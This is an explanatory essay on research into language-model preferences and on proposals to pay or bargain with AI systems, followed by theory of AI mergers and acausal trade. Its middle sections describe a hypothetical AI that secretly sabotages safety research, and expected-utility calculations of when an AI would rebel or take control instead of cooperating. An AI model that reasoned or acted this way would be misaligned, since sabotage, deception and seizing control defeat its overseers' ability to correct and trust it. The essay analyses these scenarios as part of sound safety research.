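Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered twelve models a choice of investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the returns vary. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The researchers described the choices with the utility function

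V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where a higher β means a stronger dislike of risk.

Every model was risk-averse, but β ranged from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. These estimates imply different choices between a portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% and a riskier one with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%. The portfolios' utilities are about 4.6 and 6.9 for Qwen, so it picks the riskier one, and about 3.6 and −1.4 for Ministral, so it picks the safer one.

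The models all preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and their choices rarely formed cycles. But when the two portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one position on the list, usually the first. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one of the original two also changed how strongly the models preferred one of those two to the other.

A model can rank options sensibly and still fail the position test. Suppose it scores A at 10, B at 9 and C at 4, and adds 2 points to whichever option comes first. It prefers both A and B to C in either order, but picks whichever of A and B comes first. A researcher who averages the model's choices over both orders will find a tie between A and B and no cycles. A seller who shows the model the list only once can decide which of the two it buys by putting that one first.

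Buchanan and Foster also show that further training can set a model's preferences. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a β of either 0.0001 or 0.0045, then measured 0.000087 and 0.00456 on new choices. A trader who has learned such a model's risk preferences may therefore have to learn them again after its owner next updates it.

### How the same model can pass and fail

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated Mazeika and colleagues' procedure with seven newer models. They fitted utilities to some of each model's choices, and those utilities correctly predicted the rest 94.4% of the time. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the figure was 94.3%, although Ajayi and colleagues found that the same model, without reasoning, passed only 54.1% of their sequences.

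These results are compatible. The prediction test scores each choice separately, and a rough ranking is enough to predict choices between outcomes that are far apart. The ladder test compares slightly different versions of an outcome and fails the whole sequence for one dip. Chawla and colleagues' test is demanding in a different way, since it requires the frequencies of a model's choices to be consistent with one another. An agent can fail it, as the restaurant did, even if its most frequent choices never form a cycle.

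A fitted ranking may therefore be good enough to predict which of two very different offers a model will choose. It is much less useful for predicting whether a small improvement will close a deal. Exact amounts are harder still to predict, as Ford and colleagues found when they asked models for prices.

Whether more capable models are more consistent may also depend on the test. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out, and found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. The models tended to prefer technical jobs over real estate work, and explaining concepts over giving relationship advice. Their training objectives would not explain some of their preferences, such as one for leisure.

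### Working for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman mainly wanted to know whether a model works harder for something it prefers. They had models write essays, grant proposal abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translate Chinese into English. In each prompt, they described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Some outcomes were political policies. Others were numbers of lives saved, either of people of a given country or religion or of animals of a given species.

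For each task, the model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. Three AI judges then compared the entries in both orders, without seeing what the sponsor had promised, and the majority decided. The experiment had 8,400 pairs.

If the preferred outcomes had worked as incentives, the entries written for them should have won clearly more than half the time. They won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval: 48.7 to 53.6%). The researchers found no reliable improvement in any of the 28 combinations of model and task.

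A second comparison showed that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognize it. Both prompts promised money for a children's hospital, but one also stressed the competition's importance and urged the model to do well. Entries written with that prompt won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. The table includes two further comparisons, and ties are excluded from all of them.

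| First prompt | Second prompt | Share won by the first |
|---|---|---|
| Promises an outcome the model ranks high | Promises an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do well | Doesn't urge it | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promises to fund something harmful | Promises nothing | 40.5% |

The texts themselves differed too. Urging made the incident reports about 66 words longer on average, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two.

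Zhou and Ackerman considered several other explanations for why offering the models preferred outcomes didn't improve their work. Larger differences in utility didn't produce better work, and even an offer to save 1,000 lives did no better than offering nothing, which suggests that the problem wasn't unattractive outcomes. The models also seem to have had room to improve, since urging them to do well easily beat the ordinary prompt, while offering a preferred outcome didn't. Letting them reason about the essays didn't help either, so they don't seem to have just needed time to think about what was at stake.

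The experiment didn't measure whether the models believed the promise. Suppose an outcome is worth 100 to a worker, and more effort would raise his chance of winning it from 50% to 60%. The extra effort is worth 10 to him if he trusts the sponsor, but nothing if he thinks the sponsor is imaginary, however much he wants the outcome. Quality dropped for harmful causes, which shows that what the sponsor would fund had some effect on the models' work. But the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the drop could be a trained reaction to the topic.

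Whatever the explanation, someone who hopes to offer a model something in return for work can't rely on its choices between outcomes to decide what to offer. A model may choose saving pandas over lowering a tax, but a promise to save pandas might not make it work any harder. In this experiment, a sponsor would have gotten far better results by adding a few words of encouragement than by finding out which outcomes the model preferred.

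### Paying for a decision

A model's preferences may affect what it decides to do more than how well it does it. Zhou and Ackerman describe an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and when they refused requests, but had mixed or no effects on the quality of their work. Wang and colleagues' models also showed their preferences through the tasks they chose.

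*Value Leakage* (2026) provides some evidence of an effect on effort. It reports that when a task leads to a donation, models persist longer for some recipients than for others. This doesn't contradict Zhou and Ackerman's result about single pieces of writing, because persisting with a task is partly a decision.

When a model changes its behaviour after someone offers it money, the money may not be the reason. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. They gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do, instead of deceiving the experimenters. In some versions, they offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes the model chose if it objected. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But offering money had no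 more effect than offering to take the objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare.

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) discusses a similar problem with its own experiments, which set rewards in coins against models' preferences about content. In some cases, one could argue that a model was simply choosing between actions that earned more or fewer coins. Researchers need to rule this out before they can treat a model's choices as a measure of what it would give up.

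### How coherent a partner has to be

Despite these doubts, some researchers want to make deals with AI systems that have goals their developers didn't intend. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a hypothetical AI that secretly sabotages safety research but has little chance of seizing power. Its developers would promise a donation to a foundation that furthers the AI's interests. In return, the AI would stop the sabotage, reveal what it had done and help make later systems safe.

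This proposal works only if the AI pursues its goals strategically, wants something that people can reasonably give it, and keeps to the deal in conversations other than the one where it agreed. The last condition is hard to meet because one model can hold thousands of conversations at once and may not remember any of them in later ones. Redwood Research suggests putting a summary of the deal in later prompts or training the model on documents about the deal.

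Reminding the AI of the deal may not be enough if the AI is fragmented. It might scheme in some contexts and only try to get a high score on its task in others. It could then agree to a deal while scheming that gives it no reason to change how it behaves the rest of the time. An AI might also accept for no particular reason, without having sabotaged anything. The proposal is therefore to pay only AIs that were actually scheming and can help.

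Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AIs at Redwood Research, told Transformer that AIs need only "act like they're able to make deals". On this view, an AI must behave better when someone offers it a deal than it otherwise would, and its behaviour must depend on whether people keep their promises. It doesn't have to be conscious or want the same things in every conversation.

The condition about promises distinguishes trade from trickery. Luring a moth with a lamp every night isn't trade, because the moth gets nothing in return. A model without memory of past conversations may be just as easy to fool, unless it learns from its training data how people treated earlier models.

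The condition about better behaviour is easy to misjudge, because Zhou and Ackerman's models did better work when they were urged to, even though they received nothing for it. If a model works harder after someone offers it $100, the offer may only have signalled that the task is important. The person making the offer could test this by offering $1 for an equally important task, or by checking whether the model stops responding to their offers once it knows that they have broken several promises.

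How coherent an AI needs to be depends on what the buyer wants from it. If it reveals a flaw it has hidden in some code, and she can check the flaw and pay at once, the AI only has to want the payment during that conversation. If she is buying a month of honest research, the AI's preferences have to lead it to keep the deal in thousands of later conversations. A promise never to seize power requires even more consistency, since a single copy that breaks it could cause a disaster. Pan's conditions are enough for the first purchase, but the other two need something closer to the consistent agent in the original proposal.

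### Satisfying cheap preferences

A developer might routinely give an AI some of what it wants instead of bargaining over every task. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends doing this when a preference takes few resources to satisfy, as long as the developer hasn't caught the AI behaving dangerously. For example, an AI might want a high score from the program that grades its work. Recording a high score takes almost no effort, and the AI then has less reason to cheat or take control to get one.

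To find out how much the AI needs, the developer looks for a reward that the AI values as much as a gamble with a 99% chance of its favourite cheap outcome and a 1% chance of a neutral one. This is the same method used to place Bangkok on the traveller's scale. If the neutral outcome is worth 0 and the favourite cheap outcome is worth 1, the reward is worth 0.99.

Suppose the AI thinks there is an 80% chance the developer will keep its side of the agreement. Cooperation is then worth 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.79. If the AI wants nothing beyond what the developer can easily provide, it should try to take control only if it thinks its chance of success is above about 79%.

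This calculation assumes that the AI has a fairly definite point of indifference and that its choices between gambles fit expected utility. If its preferences have gaps, it might find a range of rewards neither better nor worse than the gamble. If it favours whichever option comes first, the answer will depend on the order in which the developer lists them.

The procedure also assumes that the AI's wants are separate for each task. If they are, a developer can offer a different score each time and see what the AI chooses. But if the AI wants the company to store its weights permanently, the developer can't honestly repeat the experiment, because the company will either store them or not. She would have to rely on hypothetical questions or the AI's own reports.

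Those reports may not help much. When the proposal's author tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. In one of two attempts, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, plus another $5 for completing the task. In the other, it refused to choose. The author donated the money. Claude's denials may have been accurate, or it may have treated having such preferences as something to deny.

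A more serious risk is that the easily satisfied preferences are only part of what the AI wants. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once the developer satisfies the easy ones, the ambitious ones may have more influence over what the AI does. Similar-sounding preferences can also differ enormously in how much the developer must give up to satisfy them. A developer can easily satisfy an AI that only wants a high score, but if the AI wants its scores to shape the model the company actually uses, the developer would have to give it influence over that model.

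### Making AIs averse to risk

Instead of finding out what an AI wants, developers could try to shape how it feels about risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. The AI's ultimate goal could be anything, including making paperclips, as long as it treats money and other resources this way. Its running example is an AI whose utility from w dollars is

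u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

This function never reaches 1, so even the whole universe is worth barely more to the AI than a few hundred dollars.

Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe and would otherwise leave it with nothing. It also thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay the x dollars they promise if it cooperates. It will cooperate if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

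In whole dollars, a payment of $394 is enough. Spread over time, with future payments discounted at 10% a year, it comes to about 10 cents a day. An AI that maximized its expected resources would demand more than 98% of the universe, because 0.51 times the payment would have to exceed half the universe.

The AI's confidence that it will be paid matters more than the size of the payment. If the AI assigned a 60% chance to being paid, about $180 would be enough. At 49%, no payment would be enough, because the expected utility of cooperating could never exceed 0.49.

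The developers don't have to give the AI an exact level of risk aversion. If its aversion were 10,000 times weaker, it would cooperate for just under $4 million, which the developers might still be able to afford for a very capable AI. But an extremely risk-averse AI might choose a nearly certain chance to steal $10 over a 51% chance of being paid $394.

Forethought accepts that real preferences will be messy and depend on context. Its proposal requires only that AI systems generally prefer a good chance of a modest payment to a smaller chance of a successful rebellion. It also doesn't assume that copies of a model care about each other. One salary would be enough for all the copies if each were equally happy for any other to receive the money, but every copy would need a salary if each cared only about its own payment. Forethought recommends paying every copy, since the amounts are small.

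Buchanan and Foster's results are mildly encouraging for this plan. All twelve models were already risk-averse, and further training moved one close to a chosen target. But the models were choosing between portfolios described in text, with nothing of their own at stake. Zhou and Ackerman's results are a reason not to assume that such choices carry over to other behaviour. A developer would have to check whether a model that picks the safer portfolio also turns down a risky chance to gain resources while doing real work.

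## Merging with or trading with an agent known only through a model

If a developer offers an AI the wrong payment, the AI can refuse, and the developer can then offer something else. Two proposed forms of cooperation between very capable agents don't allow mistakes to be corrected this way. In a merger, the parties hand control to a joint agent that serves both, and afterwards neither can refuse what it does. In acausal trade, the parties have no contact, and each acts on a model of what the other wants and will do.

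### Dai's proposal to merge

Companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. Wei Dai compared the costs of each in *trade or merge?* (2008). Trading means haggling, enforcing contracts and missing good deals because each side has private information. A merged company avoids some of these costs, but its owners have to keep making sure that managers and staff work for the company rather than themselves.

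Dai suggested that two AIs could build a third that maximizes a weighted average of their utility functions, then give it everything they own and know. They would need to check its design only once, while building it, which Dai thought would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI runs. If he is right, a society of AIs might merge into one. Minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves could all adopt the same combined utility function, as long as someone they trust verifies the change. When only two groups with different functions are left, there may be no third party to do this.

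In a later discussion, Dai gave an example of why enforcement matters. Suppose everyone knows that country A would have a 90% chance of conquering country B in a war that would cost each side $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead. But if A loses the roll, it may attack anyway, which would raise B's overall chance of being conquered to 99%. After a merger, A has no separate army to attack with. This is why Dai doubts that AIs would need the kind of law that Hanson wants humans to rely on.

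Merging doesn't get rid of bargaining, though, because the parties still have to agree on the weights.

### Weighted sums and the choice of units

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi explains why the joint agent would maximize a weighted sum. Suppose the parties and the joint agent all maximize expected utility, using the same probabilities. Suppose also that whenever every party considers one lottery at least as good as another, so does the joint agent. Then, apart from the choice of zero and unit, its utility function must be

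u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ,

where u₁ to uₙ are the parties' utility functions and the weights λ can all be zero or more. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, points out that the theorem tells us little about the weights. It even allows one party to get all the weight.

The example of Ana and Ben's cottage shows how much the weights matter. Ana gets the whole summer in P, worth (1, 0), Ben gets it in Q, worth (0, 1), and they share it in R, worth (0.6, 0.6). Suppose they build a joint agent that adds their utilities, and someone changes the unit it uses for Ben's utility.

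| Ben's utilities multiplied by | Sum for P | Sum for Q | Sum for R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | R |
| 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.44 | R |
| 1.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.56 | Q |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 6.6 | Q |

Ben has the same preferences in every row, yet as the multiplier rises from 1.4 to 1.6, Ana goes from half the summer to nothing. The joint agent picks R only if the multiplier is between 2/3 and 3/2, so Ben gains by claiming to care ten times as much, and none of his choices could disprove this. Nash's product rule picks R whatever the multiplier.

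One way to avoid this problem is to agree on a deal first and then look for weights that produce it. If lotteries are available and the parties share the same beliefs, suitable weights exist for any deal that can't be improved for one party without hurting the other. But other deals may do equally well under those weights. When Ben could fall back on a friend's spare room, Nash's solution was a lottery with a 62.5% chance of R and a 37.5% chance of Q. A joint agent accepts this lottery only if the multiplier is exactly 3/2, and it is then indifferent between R, Q and every mixture of the two, so Ana and Ben would also have to build the lottery into the agent.

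Another option is to put every utility function on a standard scale, such as 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best. Oesterheld objects that this can heavily favour some parties. Suppose one agent cares enormously about something that can rarely be achieved, and another only divides outcomes into good and bad. Most decisions can move the second agent's utility from 0 to 1 but barely affect the first's, so the joint agent will nearly always serve the second. Other scales, such as giving every function the same variance, can also leave a party worse off than it would be with no deal. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) therefore recommends choosing the deal with an explicit bargaining rule.

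The Alignment Forum's *values handshakes* page describes a merger in which the weights match each side's strength or chance of winning a war. Such a merger can leave the weaker side worse off than fighting would. Suppose Ana would win a fight for the cottage 70% of the time, the fight would harm neither of them, and the winner would keep the cottage all summer. Fighting is worth 0.7 to her and 0.3 to Ben. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the weighted sum is 0.7 for P and 0.6 for R, so the joint agent gives Ana the whole summer and Ben gets nothing. A one-in-three chance of P, with R otherwise, would be worth about 0.73 to her and 0.4 to him, so both would prefer it to fighting. The problem would be milder if the joint agent made many different decisions, some of which mattered much more to Ben.

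### When the utility function won't come out

Dai's proposal requires each AI to have a utility function that someone can extract and combine with another AI's. One critic objected that even an AI that behaves like a utility maximizer might encode its utility function in a neural network in a way that makes the function hard to write down.

Dai replied that nobody needs to write the utility function down. The AIs could find the part of each network that encodes the function and have the new agent maximize a weighted average of the two outputs. He conceded that they would probably also have to look inside those parts to choose the weights. This is the cottage problem again, since one network's outputs might run from 0 to 1 and the other's from 0 to 1,000.

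Some AIs' utility functions may be too tangled up with the rest of the network to separate. Dai argued that other AIs, nearly as intelligent, would have separable utility functions and would outcompete them because they could merge. More generally, AI designers can explore many more kinds of mind than biological evolution has, and some of these will be much better at coordinating than humans.

The competitive argument holds only if the benefits of merging exceed whatever an AI loses by keeping its goals separable. Several such AIs must also exist at once, because the first one would have nobody to merge with. The language models tested so far don't look like promising candidates, since many seem to switch between several rankings of the same options.

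Large-scale coordination may not require a merger. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Dai described how copies of one AI, all loyal to the same person, could take over much larger parts of the economy than any company now owns. They would coordinate easily without an explicit utility function because they would already have the same goals. This doesn't help two AIs with different goals.

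### When the parties expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that the parties agree on the probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows what goes wrong if they don't. Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each of them values getting none of the cake at 0, half at 20 and all of it at 30. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

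If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. Suppose it instead gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each then expects

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27,

so both prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour. A robot that looks at the cake and then maximizes a fixed weighted sum can't carry it out. With equal weights it always splits the cake, for a total of 40 instead of 30. With more than two thirds of the weight on either person, it gives that person the whole cake whatever the colour.

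To carry out the bet, the robot has to change the weights as it learns, multiplying each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot observes. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice everything now scores 27, and splitting the cake scores 20. If both had given red the same probability, the weights would have kept their ratio, and Harsanyi's fixed sum would have been right.

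Over time, this can leave one party with almost nothing. If the robot faces two such questions and Alice is right both times, her weight becomes 81 times Bob's. Bob agreed because he expected to win, but he would now like to withdraw, so the merger works only if he can't. Critch and Russell also assume that each party knows the other's beliefs and has already taken them into account. Someone who proposes a merger therefore has to understand what a partner expects as well as what it wants.

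Dai's 2008 message briefly suggested averaging the parties' probabilities as well as their utilities. This doesn't help in the cake example, because a robot with averaged beliefs considers both colours equally likely and splits the cake. When a commenter later raised Critch's work as a problem for merging, Dai replied that merging AIs would use a decision procedure suited to merging. He suspected that updateless decision theory, which chooses a policy for every possible observation in advance, might already be such a procedure, though he hadn't spent much time on the question.

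Critch and Russell's own result gives him some support. A robot makes the bet if it chooses its whole policy before seeing the cake and calculates each person's expected utility using that person's own probabilities. It acts as if a coin toss had decided whether Alice or Bob has the right beliefs, and only that person's utility counts. So a merged agent can still maximize a weighted sum, but it can't have one shared view of the world and reapply fixed weights at each decision.

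### Cooperation without contact

Acausal trade goes further than merging, because the parties never meet. Oesterheld introduces it with a game based on one by the writer Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people get the same letter and can't communicate. Anyone who replies C gives each of the other nineteen $2, and anyone who replies D gets $5. Whatever the others do, a person earns $5 more by replying D. But each person gets $38 if everyone replies C, compared with $5 if everyone replies D.

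Suppose all twenty also learn from the letter that they think about such problems in very similar ways. Someone who replies C then has reason to expect that most of the others will too. Hofstadter called cooperation on this basis superrationality. It's controversial because causal decision theorists, who include many professional philosophers, consider only what a choice causes, and one person's reply doesn't affect anyone else's.

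Oesterheld extends the argument to a universe so large that many civilizations can never affect each other. Suppose a woman cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can do 1 unit of good by her own values or 100 units by the values of distant agents, perhaps by supporting art and science. If agents elsewhere face similar choices and reason as she does, her decision to help them is evidence that they will help her. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* describes the policy as benefiting such agents' values whenever that is more efficient than benefiting your own.

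Researchers call this evidential cooperation in large worlds. Treutlein distinguishes it from a narrower sense of acausal trade, in which agents simulate each other to reach a deal. He thinks only superhuman AIs could do that. But he sees no principled line between the two, since in both cases each party has to work out what the other would do while the other does the same. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) published Oesterheld's paper and lists further work in its *Overview*, but says the subject isn't currently one of its research priorities.

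The argument is easiest to make precise for computer programs that can read each other's code. Levine discusses programs that play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player always does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. One program, FairBot, searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two copies of FairBot cooperate if the limit is high enough, and no opponent can exploit them. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked proofs of this kind in the proof assistant Lean.

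FairBot doesn't need to know its opponent's utility function, but only because the game has already defined what cooperating means. A distant partner has to work that out. She needs to know

- that the other agents exist and are reasonably common;
- that their choices go along with hers, or respond to a model of hers;
- what they want to happen in a place they will never see;
- how they would divide the gains.

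A general resemblance isn't enough to meet the second condition. If she would help any agent that seems cooperative, a selfish agent could seem cooperative, take her help and give nothing back.

### Guessing what distant agents want

The third condition depends on a legible utility function, and Oesterheld is modest about how far anyone can meet it, arguing that we can get "at least weak evidence" about distant agents' values. Nearly all of these agents probably evolved or descend from creatures that did, so evolutionary psychology and the study of cultures offer some clues. Many probably care about satisfying the preferences of at least some others, such as innocent agents who can return a favour, but few will care about the Bible or the United States.

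Even with a complete model of a distant agent, an observer might not be able to tell what it wants. Oesterheld notes that humans don't satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that it would be hard to extract clear preferences from an agent that violates them. An observer faces the same difficulty with a neighbour, but can watch how the neighbour behaves.

A small mistake about values could also matter a great deal. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that has nearly all human values except a dislike of boredom, and so replays one ideal experience until the end of time. Oesterheld thinks this would still be much better than a world full of suffering. He adds that someone who tries to cooperate with distant agents doesn't have to please any particular species. We don't know whether the universe contains many different values that shade into one another, in which case a slightly wrong guess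 will please somebody else, or small clusters of values with nothing in between, in which case it may please nobody.

We can't help some agents even if we know exactly what they want. One of Oesterheld's imaginary species cares only about its own members, who couldn't exist under our laws of physics. Another wants new mathematical knowledge but counts each discovery only once, and it is so much better at mathematics than we are that we would probably only prove things it already knew.

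Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, asks more generally which utility functions make trade easy. In the ideal case, one agent likes staples and the other likes green things, so both can make green staples while giving up almost nothing. Trade is also easier if many agents share a preference, since more of them will be willing to trade, and if the preference is simple enough for others to deduce.

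Trade also depends on how a utility function counts things across the universe. If an agent wants as many staples as possible, anyone anywhere can help by making more. An agent that cares about the average quality of staples is almost impossible to trade with, because extra staples from a distant helper may lower the average. Armstrong also describes an agent that wants a large network in which every node knows the name of every other. That goal is easy to understand, but a second network elsewhere in the universe is useless to the agent.

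Agents with opposed preferences are harder still to merge or trade with. If one wants more green and another wants less, the most they can offer may be to stop working against each other. An agent is also open to extortion if distant agents can make things worse by its standards.

### Bargaining over guesses

Treutlein treats the problem as bargaining under incomplete information. Each agent knows its own type, which covers its values and circumstances, and assigns probabilities to everyone else's. When there are many agents, what one agent does for itself hardly affects its total utility. The important comparison is between the help it expects from other types and what it loses because agents of its own type spend resources on others.

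In one of his examples, two types of agent have equal resources, and each type's utility from a helper is the square root of what the helper spends on it. If each type thinks a random agent is equally likely to be of either type, all agents spend half their resources on the other type, and everyone gains about 41% compared with no cooperation. But an agent may take its own existence as evidence that its type is common. If each type thinks a random agent has only a 1/4 chance of being the other type, all agents spend 10% of their resources on the other type and expect to gain about 5%.

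Armstrong had called this effect the double decrease, because agents that are less confident that the other type exists give it less and also expect less back. The effect is weaker if returns diminish faster, because the first resources an agent spends on the other type then do far more good than the last ones it spends on itself. The table applies Treutlein's formulas to square-root returns and to logarithmic returns with a billion units of resources per agent.

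| Probability of the other type | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 9% |

The value of cooperating depends heavily on how quickly returns fall, which an agent would also have to guess about partners it has never met. In the model, every agent also maximizes expected utility and starts from the same prior probabilities. Treutlein calls relaxing the common prior an important task for future work.

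The agents also have to pick the same deal without talking. Treutlein suggests that they might settle on the Nash bargaining solution because its conditions are plausible enough that others might choose it too. But the solution depends on what happens without a deal, and it's unclear what that would be when nobody bargains. Some agents might also prefer a smaller group. In one of his examples, three agents get 3 each if they don't cooperate, and the Nash solution gives them about 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67. The first two could get 5 each by helping only each other. A distant agent therefore has to guess which group its partners consider themselves part of.

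Practical conclusions are imprecise because they rely on so much guesswork. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden guesses that this kind of cooperation makes influencing how AI treats alien civilizations between 1.5 and 10 times more valuable. His estimate depends on an intuition that we would care a little about those civilizations' values even without such cooperation.

### Norms in place of individual models

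Critch has proposed a way to cooperate with distant agents without modelling any one of them. He thinks civilizations would waste effort on separate trades with each other, especially if each had to simulate the other simulating it. They would do better to work out which norms nearly all reflective civilizations would accept, and follow those. He thinks human moral philosophy has long been attempting something like this.

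Critch's main candidate is respect for boundaries. Cells have membranes, people have skin, families have fences and states have borders. Most of us think a norm of getting consent before entering a home, which protects a boundary, is more important than a norm of copying this season's fashions, which doesn't. Critch suspects that alien civilizations would agree, and would want each other's consent before visiting. He doesn't expect AIs to discover and obey such norms automatically.

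A norm of consent requires much less knowledge than a trade does. It works even for a partner with no utility function, since the café that couldn't rank its two lamps would still object if someone swapped them without asking. It also avoids the question of units. But consent requires some way to ask, and an agent has no way to ask distant civilizations. In practice, the norm mostly applies to an agent's neighbours, who can complain if it misjudges what they want.

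Critch's evidence that the norm is universal comes from life on Earth, so the claim could be wrong about aliens in the same way as Oesterheld's guesses. Following the norm also forgoes some of the benefits of a successful trade, because leaving someone alone isn't the same as doing 100 units of good by their values.

### Mistakes that nobody corrects

If a helper misjudges what a distant agent wants, it never learns that its help was useless, because the distant agent can't refuse the help. A merchant who misjudges what a restaurant wants finds out when the restaurant turns down her offer.

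In his invitation to comment on his draft, Oesterheld argues that distant civilizations don't have to check whether we helped them, just as someone playing against an exact copy of herself doesn't have to check what the copy did. It's enough that both sides reason alike. This answers the fear of cheating, but similar reasoning guarantees at most that both sides try to help. They may also make the same mistakes, and those wouldn't cancel out however many partners there were.

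How much this matters depends on the stakes. Suppose the woman who cares about suffering can either do 1 unit of good for her own values or try to help distant agents who will try just as hard and just as accurately to help her. The table shows the minimum probability of a correct guess at which cooperation is the better choice.

| Value of a correct guess | If a wrong guess does nothing | If a wrong guess does equal harm |
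|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 1% | Above 50.5% |
| 2 | Above 50% | Above 75% |

Even a very poor model of her partners is good enough when 100 units are at stake and a mistake can't do harm, but she needs to understand them fairly well if only 2 units are at stake or a mistake can do harm. These figures assume that everyone's choices match perfectly, so real thresholds would be higher.

Oesterheld considers the objection that we can never be sure enough of anyone else's values to act on them. He replies that we don't know how common our own values are either, so we shouldn't assume they deserve special treatment. This is fair as a point about how common values are, but we still know much more about what our own values require than what other people's require. He accepts elsewhere that an agent will act less on values it is very unsure about, even if it gives them a high weight.

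Most of his practical advice can hold up despite this. He suggests supporting concerns that many agents are likely to share, not seriously harming others' values for small gains, and making sure that better-informed successors, including AIs, can take up the question. A precise deal with one imagined partner is much more fragile, particularly if the partner cares about averages, has opponents, or would gain only slightly.

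Merging is safer than acausal trade in one respect, because the parties can talk first. Ana and Ben could ask what their joint agent would do in a hundred different situations and refuse to switch it on if they disliked the answers. That would expose a mistake like the factor of ten in Ben's unit, but not mistakes about situations they hadn't thought of, which they couldn't correct after handing over control. They could merge for only one summer, or each keep a veto, but then they would again be separate parties who have to enforce an agreement, which Dai wanted to avoid.
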